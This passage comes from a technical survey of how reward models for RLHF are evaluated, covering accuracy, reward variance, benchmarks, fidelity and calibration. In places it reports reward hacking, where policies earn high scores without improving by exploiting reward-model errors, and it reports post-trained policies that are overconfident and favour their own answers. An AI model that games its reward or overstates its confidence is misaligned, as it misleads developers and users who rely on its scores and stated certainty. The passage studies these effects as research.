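where J is a policy's average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised against the proxy, and π\* is the policy optimised against the gold reward with the same settings. If the starting policy has an average gold reward of 1.0, training on the gold reward raises it to 3.0 and training on the proxy raises it to 2.2, the ratio is 0.6. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. A value of 0 means that the proxy brought no improvement, and a negative value means that it made the policy worse. The ratio allows comparisons between gold rewards with different scales. It also avoids having to find the best policy possible at a given KL divergence, which nobody can compute.

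The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, and policies from reward models with similar accuracy differed considerably. They also report the mean reciprocal rank of the policy from the most accurate proxy, which is 1 if that policy always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, while picking one of the nine proxies at random would give 0.31. Choosing by accuracy is much better than guessing, but it often fails to pick the best reward model.

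The variation is partly due to the kind of errors a reward model makes. Suppose that a proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If s_q is the standard deviation of the responses' true quality and s_e that of the noise, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(s_q / s_e) / 180°

share of the possible best-of-n gain = s_q / √(s_q² + s_e²)

When the noise varies as much as the quality does, accuracy is 75%, and best-of-n with the proxy achieves 71% of the improvement it would with the gold reward. At 70% accuracy the share is 59%, and at 90% it is 95%. If all errors were independent noise of this kind, accuracy would fully determine the outcome of best-of-n. Wen and colleagues found outliers from the relationship expected under such noise, and proxies with similar accuracy differed in whether stronger optimisation eventually lowered the gold reward. These results suggest that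 some errors were not independent noise. The D-first model is a simple example, because its only error is to overrate the worst response.

A synthetic gold reward makes the experiment practical but limits what it can show about human preferences. The ten reward models shared a base model and a dataset, and differed only in random label noise. If the dataset favoured confident answers, for example, the gold reward and its proxies would probably all favour them too, and comparing them would not reveal the bias. A reward model trained on human labels can have systematic errors that its human judges do not share. The correlation with human judgments could therefore be lower, especially since the noise ceiling also makes accuracy measured on human labels less precise. The 90 combinations are also weaker evidence than 90 independent results would be, because they come from only ten reward models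 and the policies optimised against them.

### Which test pairs are most informative

The correlation also depended on which pairs the test contained. Wen and colleagues ranked several responses to each prompt by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive when the preferred response came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, it was most predictive when the preferred response came from near the top and the rejected one from the middle. They suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively, so its policy produces better responses, which the reward model must rank correctly. Pairing good answers with obviously bad ones would therefore be a poor way to test a reward model for PPO.

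The correlation also depended on which prompts were used to test the reward model. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the policy's results on mathematics, whereas accuracy on the other four categories had correlations between 0.24 and 0.34. A developer who wants better mathematics results from best-of-n should therefore test the reward model on mathematics. With PPO, however, the correlation between accuracy and results on mathematics was only 0.15, possibly because PPO trains a single set of weights on all the prompts, so what the policy learns from one kind of prompt affects how it answers another. Rewording the test prompts also steadily weakened the correlation for PPO, but had less effect for best-of-n.

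Comparing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt usually worked better than adding prompts. But labeling costs depend on the number of comparisons, and ranking five responses takes more comparisons than choosing between two. When Wen and colleagues simulated a fixed budget of noisy comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n, though the benefit soon diminished, but they made no significant difference for PPO.

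### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why PPO and similar algorithms, such as GRPO, need more than a correct ranking. These algorithms reinforce responses that score above the average for a prompt. If all the responses the policy is likely to write have almost the same score, training gets little signal, even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

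They measure the differences by the reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model r gives to a policy's responses to one prompt. It equals

Var(r) = ½ E[ (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))² ]

where y and y′ are two responses drawn independently from the policy. Suppose that a policy is equally likely to write three responses. If their scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, the variance is about 0.17. If their scores are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, the ranking is the same but the variance is 2,500 times smaller.

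Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the average is over the training prompts and uses the policy at the start of training. In the example, reducing the variance by a factor of 2,500 raises this minimum by a factor of about 14. The result holds for the gold reward as well as the proxy. The proof uses the fact that low variance makes the gradient small, and then shows that the gradient cannot quickly grow. This is a lower bound on training time, so low variance guarantees slow training, but high variance does not guarantee that training will be fast or that the policy will move in the right direction.

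A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly. A very inaccurate one can train it quickly if one good response scores far higher than everything else, because the policy moves straight to that response and the order of the rest hardly matters. The A-first model could work this way despite its 50% accuracy. Razin and colleagues show that reward models both effective and ineffective for training exist at almost every level of accuracy, but they do not conclude that accuracy is undesirable. For best-of-n, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because the method uses only the order of the scores.

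The best reward model can differ between policies because reward variance depends on which responses the policy is likely to write. For example, one reward model might give a high score only to a worked proof and another only to a numerical check, even though both answers are equally good. A policy that sometimes writes proofs but almost never writes numerical checks will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy cannot reflect this difference.

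The proofs assume exact gradients and very small updates, whereas real algorithms estimate the gradient from a sample of responses. The lower bound applies to ordinary language models, but the comparisons between reward models assume a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every possible response to every prompt. A real language model shares parameters between responses, so learning to write one good answer can also make similar answers more likely.

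To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on the same prompts but varied the share of on-policy pairs. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. The gold reward labelled all the pairs. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the differences between the gold reward's scores without changing the scores' order. Before using the reward models, they put them all on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold.

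| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
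| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy with RLOO, an algorithm similar to PPO that needs less computation. Training on the compressed gold reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. Such a proxy would have a normalised drop ratio above 1. The gold reward had a lower variance than any of the five trained models. With longer training the proxies lost their advantage, as the gold reward levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell. High variance is therefore most valuable in short training runs, which are common in RLHF, while accuracy matters more as training continues.

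After one epoch, the rank correlation with the increase in gold reward was 0.71 for reward variance, 0.20 for accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.54 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.83. But these figures come from only six reward models, too few for even 0.83 to be statistically significant. One of the six, the compressed gold reward, also strongly influences the correlations because it has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the other five, which were trained, in the same order, so their results cannot show which of the two made the difference. The experiment establishes that a policy can improve slowly under an accurate reward model, but not how often ordinary training produces such a reward model.

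A further experiment used four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, and starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. Which reward model increased gold reward the most depended on the starting policy, as the theory predicts. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it produced the largest increase in the reward model's own score. Gold reward did not rise as much because the model was too inaccurate, and high variance helps only if differences in score reflect differences in quality.

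### Testing on the policy's own responses

The table is also relevant to whether test pairs should come from the policy that the reward model will train. Of the five reward models, the one trained without on-policy pairs was the most accurate on UltraFeedback responses and the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this combination trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without improving. They conclude that accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading.

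Wen and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They built each test set from a single model's responses, including a set from the Llama model they were optimising, and compared how well accuracy on each set predicted the final policies.

| Source of test responses | Rank correlation, best-of-n | Rank correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B (the model being optimised) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
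| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The model's own responses gave the highest correlation for PPO, but the margins of error, about 0.04, are large enough to account for their lead over RewardBench and Qwen2. They gave the lowest correlation for best-of-n, which is surprising because best-of-n chooses directly among those responses. Wen and colleagues conclude that sampling from the model being optimised may not be necessary, and that the quality of the responses in a pair matters more than which model wrote them.

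The two experiments varied different things, which probably explains most of the disagreement. Wen's team trained its reward models with different amounts of random label noise. A noisier reward model is likely to be worse on responses from any model, so any reasonable test set will rank the ten reward models in roughly the right order. Razin's team varied the source of the training responses, which made some reward models better on UltraFeedback and others better on the policy's responses, so their order depended on the test set.

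Developers usually choose between reward models trained on different datasets, which is closer to the situation Razin and colleagues studied. The test should therefore include some of the policy's own responses. Those responses will change during training, and the starting policy may rarely write the excellent answers that a reward model for PPO later has to rank. Adding the best responses from a stronger model or an earlier PPO run would help to cover such answers.

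### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that language models trained with moderately accurate reward models outperform those trained with highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied the reward models' accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps. For all three qualities, the best policies came from reward models of intermediate accuracy.

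"Highly accurate" here means accuracies of about 69% for relevance, 77% for factuality and 70% for completeness, the highest among the reward models used in training. The experiment did not test reward models with 90% accuracy. Other reward models scored the final policies, but their accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% were barely higher, and no people checked the results. If one of these scoring models shared an error with a moderately accurate reward model used in training, a policy that exploited the error would appear to have improved.

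The method of comparison also makes a paradoxical result more likely, in which the most accurate reward model does not produce the best policy. Chen and colleagues trained policies with many reward models, measured them at regular intervals and identified the top performers. Only one reward model for each quality can be the most accurate, so when there are many others and the scores are noisy, one of the others will probably produce the top policy by chance, even if greater accuracy helps on average. Repeating the runs with different random seeds and comparing average results at each level of accuracy would be a fairer test.

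Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give rewards better suited to the task. The evidence for this varies by task. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the best-performing one gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher but less variable rewards for factuality, and lower but more variable rewards for completeness. Reward variance might explain the results for relevance and completeness, but not for factuality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one dataset, one family of language models and one reward model architecture. Their results are compatible with the finding that accuracy alone does not determine how well a reward model trains a policy, but are weak evidence that developers should prefer less accurate reward models.

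### What the public benchmarks predict

Most developers choose a reward model from public benchmark scores, so they need to know what those scores have been shown to predict. Lambert and colleagues released the original RewardBench in 2024 with 2,985 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected response. Some pairs consist of a correct program and one with a bug. The scores had not been validated against trained policies, and Lambert and colleagues called for more research on how the two are related.

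Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, later found a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top reward models and the quality of the policies they produced. Correlations are unstable among candidates that all score highly, so the negative sign may not be reliable. Even so, the RewardBench score would not have helped a developer choose between these leading models.

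Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) is a benchmark with two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare responses from two anonymous models. The second has 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt from a single model. A reward model therefore cannot do well on the second part just by recognising a stronger model's style, and has to tell correct responses from incorrect ones. This is difficult even for large reward models. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward chose the correct response 70% of the time on a test of general knowledge, but only 49% of the time on programming tasks.

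To validate PPE, Frick and colleagues trained language models with a selection of reward models and had Chatbot Arena users compare the results. Of these validations, this one comes closest to measuring what developers want to know, because people judged the finished policies. However, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align* that the training method was DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses. If a reward model only decides which response in a DPO pair counts as preferred, the size of the difference in score has no effect. A reward model with low variance could therefore do well in this validation even if policies trained on it with PPO would improve slowly.

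*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts. Most prompts have one correct response and three incorrect ones, and a reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct response highest. Guessing therefore scores 25% instead of 50%. This format would distinguish between the two reward models in the opening example, since only the A-first model chooses the best response. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, whereas many older benchmarks took their prompts from the same tests that developers use to evaluate policies. That overlap could make the correlation between benchmark scores and policy scores look stronger than it is.

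Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best model in the published ranking averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising on-topic answers but only 66.3% at judging whether a response had followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding a particular letter. One section contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on this section if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and gives the correct answers similar scores. This test complements reward variance, which also counts differences between equally good answers. A large gap between the scores for "red" and "green" would increase the variance but only train the policy to prefer one colour.

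Malik and colleagues report that benchmark scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results and give a helpful signal for PPO. They also found that PPO results can get much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different base model families, so they advise against simply choosing the highest-scoring reward model. Lai and colleagues describe these PPO results less favourably, as evidence that current benchmarks often fail to predict the final policy's performance. Both descriptions are consistent with best-of-n results being easier to predict than PPO results, as they were in Wen's experiment.

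| Benchmark | What the reward model has to do | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Choose between two responses | None with trained policies |
| RM-Bench | Choose between two responses that may differ subtly or in style | Best-of-n on programming and mathematics, with one language model |
| PPE | Predict users' votes, and recognise correct responses among 32 by one model | Chatbot Arena votes on policies trained with DPO |
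| RewardBench 2 | Find the one correct response among four | Best-of-n and PPO |

*RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its test produced larger gains from best-of-n on the programming test HumanEval and the mathematics test MATH. This is useful evidence for anyone using best-of-n on similar problems, but weak evidence about PPO, where the policy changes during training and the sizes of the score differences matter.

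### Checking a reward model's reasons

Some newer reward models are generative, meaning they write an explanation before choosing a response. Lai and colleagues compared two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had nearly identical accuracy on three benchmarks. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on tests of science, mathematics, coding, instruction-following and conversation improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

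A reward model that ranks replies accurately may still produce a poor policy if its reasons are unsound. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and a generative reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives the reply's bullet points as its reason. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. Lai and colleagues call a correct choice with an unsound explanation "spurious correctness". On HelpSteer3, it accounted for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

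The proposed fidelity score is the share of all pairs for which the reward model's choice and explanation are both right. To judge the explanations, Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation for each pair and then checks whether the reward model's explanation identifies the same deciding factors. RRM-32B chose correctly on 74.7% of the HelpSteer3 pairs, but its fidelity score was 30.6%. The table gives Pearson correlations with the average performance of the trained policies.

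| Benchmark | Label accuracy | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.220 | 0.963 |

The contrast is large, but it depends heavily on RRM-32B, one of only seven reward models in the comparison. Using the published scores of the other six, label accuracy has correlations of 0.81 on HelpSteer3, 0.66 on RewardBench 2 and 0.65 on PPE, while the fidelity score has correlations of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92. The fidelity score still correlates more strongly, but by a much smaller margin. The clearest evidence for its value to developers is that it flagged one reward model that had normal accuracy but ruined the policy.

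The fidelity score predicted policy performance less reliably when the reward models were similar. Training Qwen3-14B further to choose the right labels lowered its fidelity score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy trained with it improved slightly, from an average of 59.1 to 59.4. When Lai and colleagues trained the same model to give matching explanations as well as correct choices, its fidelity score rose to 54.0% and the policy's average to 61.7. That result supports their training method, but the reward models were trained to do well on a measure very close to the fidelity score.

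Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest rates of spurious correctness, between 1.6% and 5.6%. It wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, so these low rates may partly reflect agreement with itself. Lai and colleagues checked its verdicts against human annotators, and they acknowledge that a pair can have more than one valid explanation. The fidelity score can't be computed for ordinary reward models, which output a number without reasons.

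### Harm-aware accuracy

Harm-aware accuracy, from *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), is a version of ranking accuracy that ignores some errors that are unlikely to affect training. For example, the policy's own responses to a prompt might score 1.0 on average, while the reward model gives the preferred response in a test pair 0.2 and the rejected one 0.6. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy does not, because both responses score below the average and training will generally make neither more likely. If the rejected response had scored 1.4, training might have reinforced it, and both measures would count an error.

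For one preferred response y⁺ and one rejected response y⁻, the reward model gets credit when

r(x, y⁻) < max( r(x, y⁺), V(x) )

where V(x) is the average score of a sample of the policy's responses to the prompt. A developer therefore has to recompute harm-aware accuracy for each policy, but this takes far less computation than training one.

Their theory also implies that some reward model errors are beneficial. In one simulation, the best response has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre response has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the mediocre response is much more likely at the start, training on the gold rewards first concentrates the policy on it, and progress then stalls. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 lets the policy move directly to the best one. The proofs assume a single prompt, a simple linear policy and exact gradients, but Shang and colleagues saw a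 similar effect when training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. In some cases, however, half credit worked better.

Shang and colleagues then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing a reward model by harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible improvement than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But the correlations stayed below 0.4 in the main experiment and were sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so the results for any one language model are compatible with no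 relationship. The consistent advantage of harm-aware accuracy across language models and datasets is better evidence for the measure than any single correlation.

The definition has a weakness when the test responses are much worse than the policy's own. If a reward model scores every rejected response below the policy's average, its harm-aware accuracy is 100%, however it orders the pairs. Any ranking errors in those pairs are probably harmless, but the test would not measure how the reward model ranks the better responses on which training depends. The measure can also count a serious error as correct. If the preferred response is the best available and the reward model scores it below average, training would discourage a response it should reinforce.

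These correlations are lower than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO, even though Shang and colleagues chose reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. One likely reason is that the 13 reward models in Shang and colleagues' study differed in much more than label noise, as the candidates in a real project would. A developer can still use accuracy to reject a reward model that performs close to chance on relevant prompts. To choose among the rest, it is safer to train a policy with each of a few candidates, from the intended starting model, and have labelers compare the policies' outputs.

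## Calibration of reward models and policies

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, but PPO depends on those differences. Developers can test the differences by comparing the preference probabilities they imply with labelers' choices. For the finished policy, developers can compare the probability it gives each possible answer, or the confidence it states, with how often it is correct. Both kinds of agreement are called calibration, but one can hold without the other.

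If labelers favor confident mistakes, a reward model can predict their choices with perfectly calibrated probabilities, and a policy trained on it can still be overconfident. Conversely, multiplying every reward and the KL coefficient β by ten ruins the reward model's calibration but does not change the optimal policy or its calibration.

### Calibration error

Suppose a reward model scores one response 1.1 higher than another. The predicted probability that labelers prefer the first response is σ(1.1), or 75%. The developers collect 100 pairs with a gap of about 1.1, and labelers prefer the higher-scoring response in 60 of them. The prediction is off by 15 points, more than the sampling margin of about 10. A preference of 60% corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, so dividing every score by 2.7 would correct the error for these pairs. Ranking accuracy would stay the same, because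 dividing by a positive number does not change which response scores higher.

A reliability diagram shows such errors across the whole range of predictions. Developers sort the predictions into bins and plot the observed frequency in each bin against the average predicted probability. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and the bin above lies 15 points below it, which indicates overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps:

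ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |observed frequency in b − average prediction in b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N the total. If the test also had 300 pairs with an average prediction of 55% and an observed frequency of 57%, the ECE would be 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 2, or about 5 points.

ECE can be low for a useless model. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model that always predicts the average puts everything in one bin and has an ECE of zero. This would be true of a reward model that gave every pair a probability of 50%, if the order of the responses were random. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, can distinguish such a model from a useful one. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25, and predictions that separate likely winners from likely losers can score lower.

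Chance also inflates ECE, because errors in either direction count as positive. With 100 pairs in each bin and true probabilities near 75%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 3.5 percentage points. The result also depends on whether the test labels are single labels or majority votes. If each labeler independently prefers a response with a probability of 75%, the majority of three prefers it 84% of the time, so a reward model calibrated to single labels looks underconfident when developers test it on majority votes.

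When a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. A model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer therefore has a lower ECE as its accuracy rises toward 95%, even though its confidence still doesn't indicate which answers are likely to be wrong.

### Reward scale and the KL penalty

A badly scaled reward model changes how hard training pushes the policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, derives the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective. For one prompt, add the constraint that the probabilities sum to one and set the derivative for each response to zero. The result is that log(π / π_SFT) equals r / β plus a constant, so

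π\*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward appears only in the ratio r / β. Multiplying all rewards by c therefore has the same effect as dividing β by c, a property that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) calls scale-equivariance.

Suppose the fine-tuned model is equally likely to write A or B, and β is 0.5. With a reward gap of 1.1, the best policy writes A with odds of e^2.2 to 1, or 90% of the time. With the corrected gap of 0.41, it writes A only 69% of the time. The overconfident reward model has the same effect as lowering β from 0.5 to about 0.18. Best-of-n would choose A in both cases.

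Developers who tune β separately for each reward model will compensate for a uniform error in scale without noticing it. The error causes problems if they replace the reward model and keep the old β, or if they compare two reward models at the same β and attribute the difference in results to the models' quality. If a reward model is overconfident about code but well calibrated on essays, no single β is right for both.

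Some training methods rescale the rewards. Reward whitening subtracts the batch mean from each score and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that this makes the effective KL coefficient equal to β times the standard deviation, so the penalty weakens as the policy's scores grow more alike. GRPO applies the same kind of normalisation to each prompt's group of responses, which *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a change in the effective temperature. Multiplying all scores by ten therefore doesn't change the rewards that GRPO uses. However, a prompt with two nearly equal answers can change the policy as much as one with a clearly better answer, because normalisation removes the calibrated size of the difference.

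DPO combines reward scale and KL strength in a single coefficient, β. According to *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), β equals λ / s, where λ is the weight on the KL penalty and s is the amount of noise in labelers' choices. A λ of 0.1 with an s of 1 gives the same loss as a λ of 0.2 with an s of 2. Developers therefore can't infer how noisy their labels are from a β that works well.

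### Score levels across prompts

Pairwise calibration does not show whether a score of 2 means the same thing on two prompts. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores changes neither the reliability diagram nor the reward model's training loss.

The constants do not affect the best policy either, since Z(x) cancels them, but they do affect any comparison of scores between prompts. A rule that discards demonstrations scoring below 1 might remove good answers to one prompt and keep bad answers to another. A higher average reward on coding than on essays does not show that the policy is better at coding. To compare quality across prompts, developers need direct quality ratings, or win rates against a reference answer of known quality for each prompt.

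### Anthropic's preference models

The most detailed early evidence on reward model calibration comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), by the Anthropic team that collected HH-RLHF. The team trained reward models, which it calls preference models, with up to 52 billion parameters. It held out 35% of the data to test calibration and plotted ranking accuracy against the difference in score between responses. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry curve very closely. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident, meaning that crowdworkers chose the response it scored higher more often than its scores implied.

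This result covers only pairs with a fairly clear winner, because the team excluded comparisons on which crowdworkers reported the weakest available preference. A gap that implied 75% would probably correspond to a smaller majority if those comparisons were included. The probabilities also describe the crowdworkers' judgments, which matched the researchers' only about 63% of the time. On a separate set of human-written comparisons, the reward model made three confident mistakes, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the polished answer got the details of American presidential elections wrong.

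Bai and colleagues also tested whether the scores predicted preferences between policies. A difference of 1 in reward should correspond to a win rate of 73%, or about 174 points on the Elo rating scale. They had crowdworkers compare versions of the policy saved during RLHF, and the resulting Elo scores did not match the reward model's predictions. The reward model was therefore poorly calibrated on the policies' own responses, despite its good results on held-out pairs. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the shift in the distribution of responses.

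To remedy this, they collected new comparisons from RLHF policies, which they updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. The final reward model, trained on all the data, was 74% accurate on pairs from the original model, 70% on pairs from best-of-n sampling and 67% on pairs from the RLHF policies. Accuracy can fall without calibration getting worse, because good responses tend to have similar scores, and a calibrated model that predicts 60% for a close pair should be wrong 40% of the time. A separate reliability diagram for each source would distinguish harder pairs from overconfident predictions.

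A controlled experiment provides better evidence that the new comparisons helped. The team trained two policies, each with a reward model based on about 44,000 comparisons. One reward model used only the original comparisons, while the other used an equal mixture from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

The scale of the rewards probably had little effect in Bai and colleagues' work. The KL coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was typically below 0.1. An error that doubled every reward would therefore have changed little. They also saw no good reason to use the preference score directly as the reward, and suggested that stronger penalties for bad behaviour might work better.

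### Calibration and accuracy on RewardBench 2

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured calibration for the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They converted each model's scores for the four responses to a prompt into probabilities that each was the correct one. They pooled these probabilities across prompts and responses, sorted them into ten equal-width bins and computed ECE. They left out the section whose prompts have several correct answers, because it does not fit this format.

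Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but some ranked higher on one measure than on the other. The relationship was strongest for detecting off-topic answers and for safety, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that relevance and safety come in degrees, so confidence can rise with quality, whereas a small error can make a mathematical answer completely wrong.

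This test measures something different from pairwise calibration. Thies and colleagues prove that calibrated probabilities for pairs do not guarantee calibrated probabilities for the top choice, or vice versa. RewardBench 2 also has a designated correct response for each prompt instead of a distribution of human preferences. If half of labelers prefer a well-written but false response, a reward model that predicts this correctly will look miscalibrated. A reward model that gave each of the four responses 25% would have an ECE of zero, so developers should use ECE only alongside accuracy.

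The formula in the paper's appendix divides each response's score by the sum of the four scores. For a Bradley–Terry model, whose scores are log-odds, this is correct only if "score" means the exponential of the model's output. Dividing raw outputs would make the probabilities depend on the arbitrary constant that can be added to all of a prompt's scores.

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so higher accuracy at the same confidence lowers ECE. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports three 32-billion-parameter models on the original RewardBench, with accuracies of 69.6%, 81.0% and 90.9% and ECEs of 26.7, 10.6 and 5.2 points. If all three were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence would be 96%, 92% and 96%, and the most accurate model would have a lower ECE than the least accurate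 almost entirely because it was right more often. These figures use coarse categories of quality, so they are not directly comparable with the results on RewardBench 2.

Thies and colleagues leave open how a reward model's calibration affects a policy trained with it. The Anthropic experiment remains more informative because RewardBench 2 contains fixed responses and cannot show whether calibration persists through training.

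### Overconfidence in finished policies

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI measured the calibration of the policy itself, GPT-4, on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, before and after post-training. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but post-training made the match considerably worse.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports the same pattern in six open models. It compares each base model with its instruction-tuned version, which was tested both with plain text and in the chat format that users normally see. The table gives ECE in percentage points, based on the probabilities of all four answer options.

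| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Instruction tuning raised ECE by 13.1 points on average, although accuracy also rose by 3.7 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points to ECE and 1.1 to accuracy. The Brier score also worsened for every model. The experiment shows that post-training damages calibration but not which stage is responsible, because "instruction-tuned" covers SFT, preference training and any reinforcement learning.

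The same researchers asked models how likely a given answer was to be correct, and placed the answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's. Models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn, depending on how the question was asked. The researchers call this an ownership bias. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered average ECE by 10 to 26 points. However, they asked about all four options, three of which are wrong, so almost anything that makes an overconfident model less confident would lower its ECE in this test.

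In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined the reward model as a possible cause of overconfidence. They took responses from RewardBench and added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When they gave a reward model two copies of the same response, it consistently scored the copy with the higher confidence above the other, even if labelers had rejected that response. They then trained policies and asked them to state their confidence on questions with known answers. The table shows Llama3-8B's results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when it answered without working through the problem first.

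| Training | Accuracy | ECE (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 20.8 | 0.59 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 | 0.58 |
| PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 22.2 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 | 0.58 |

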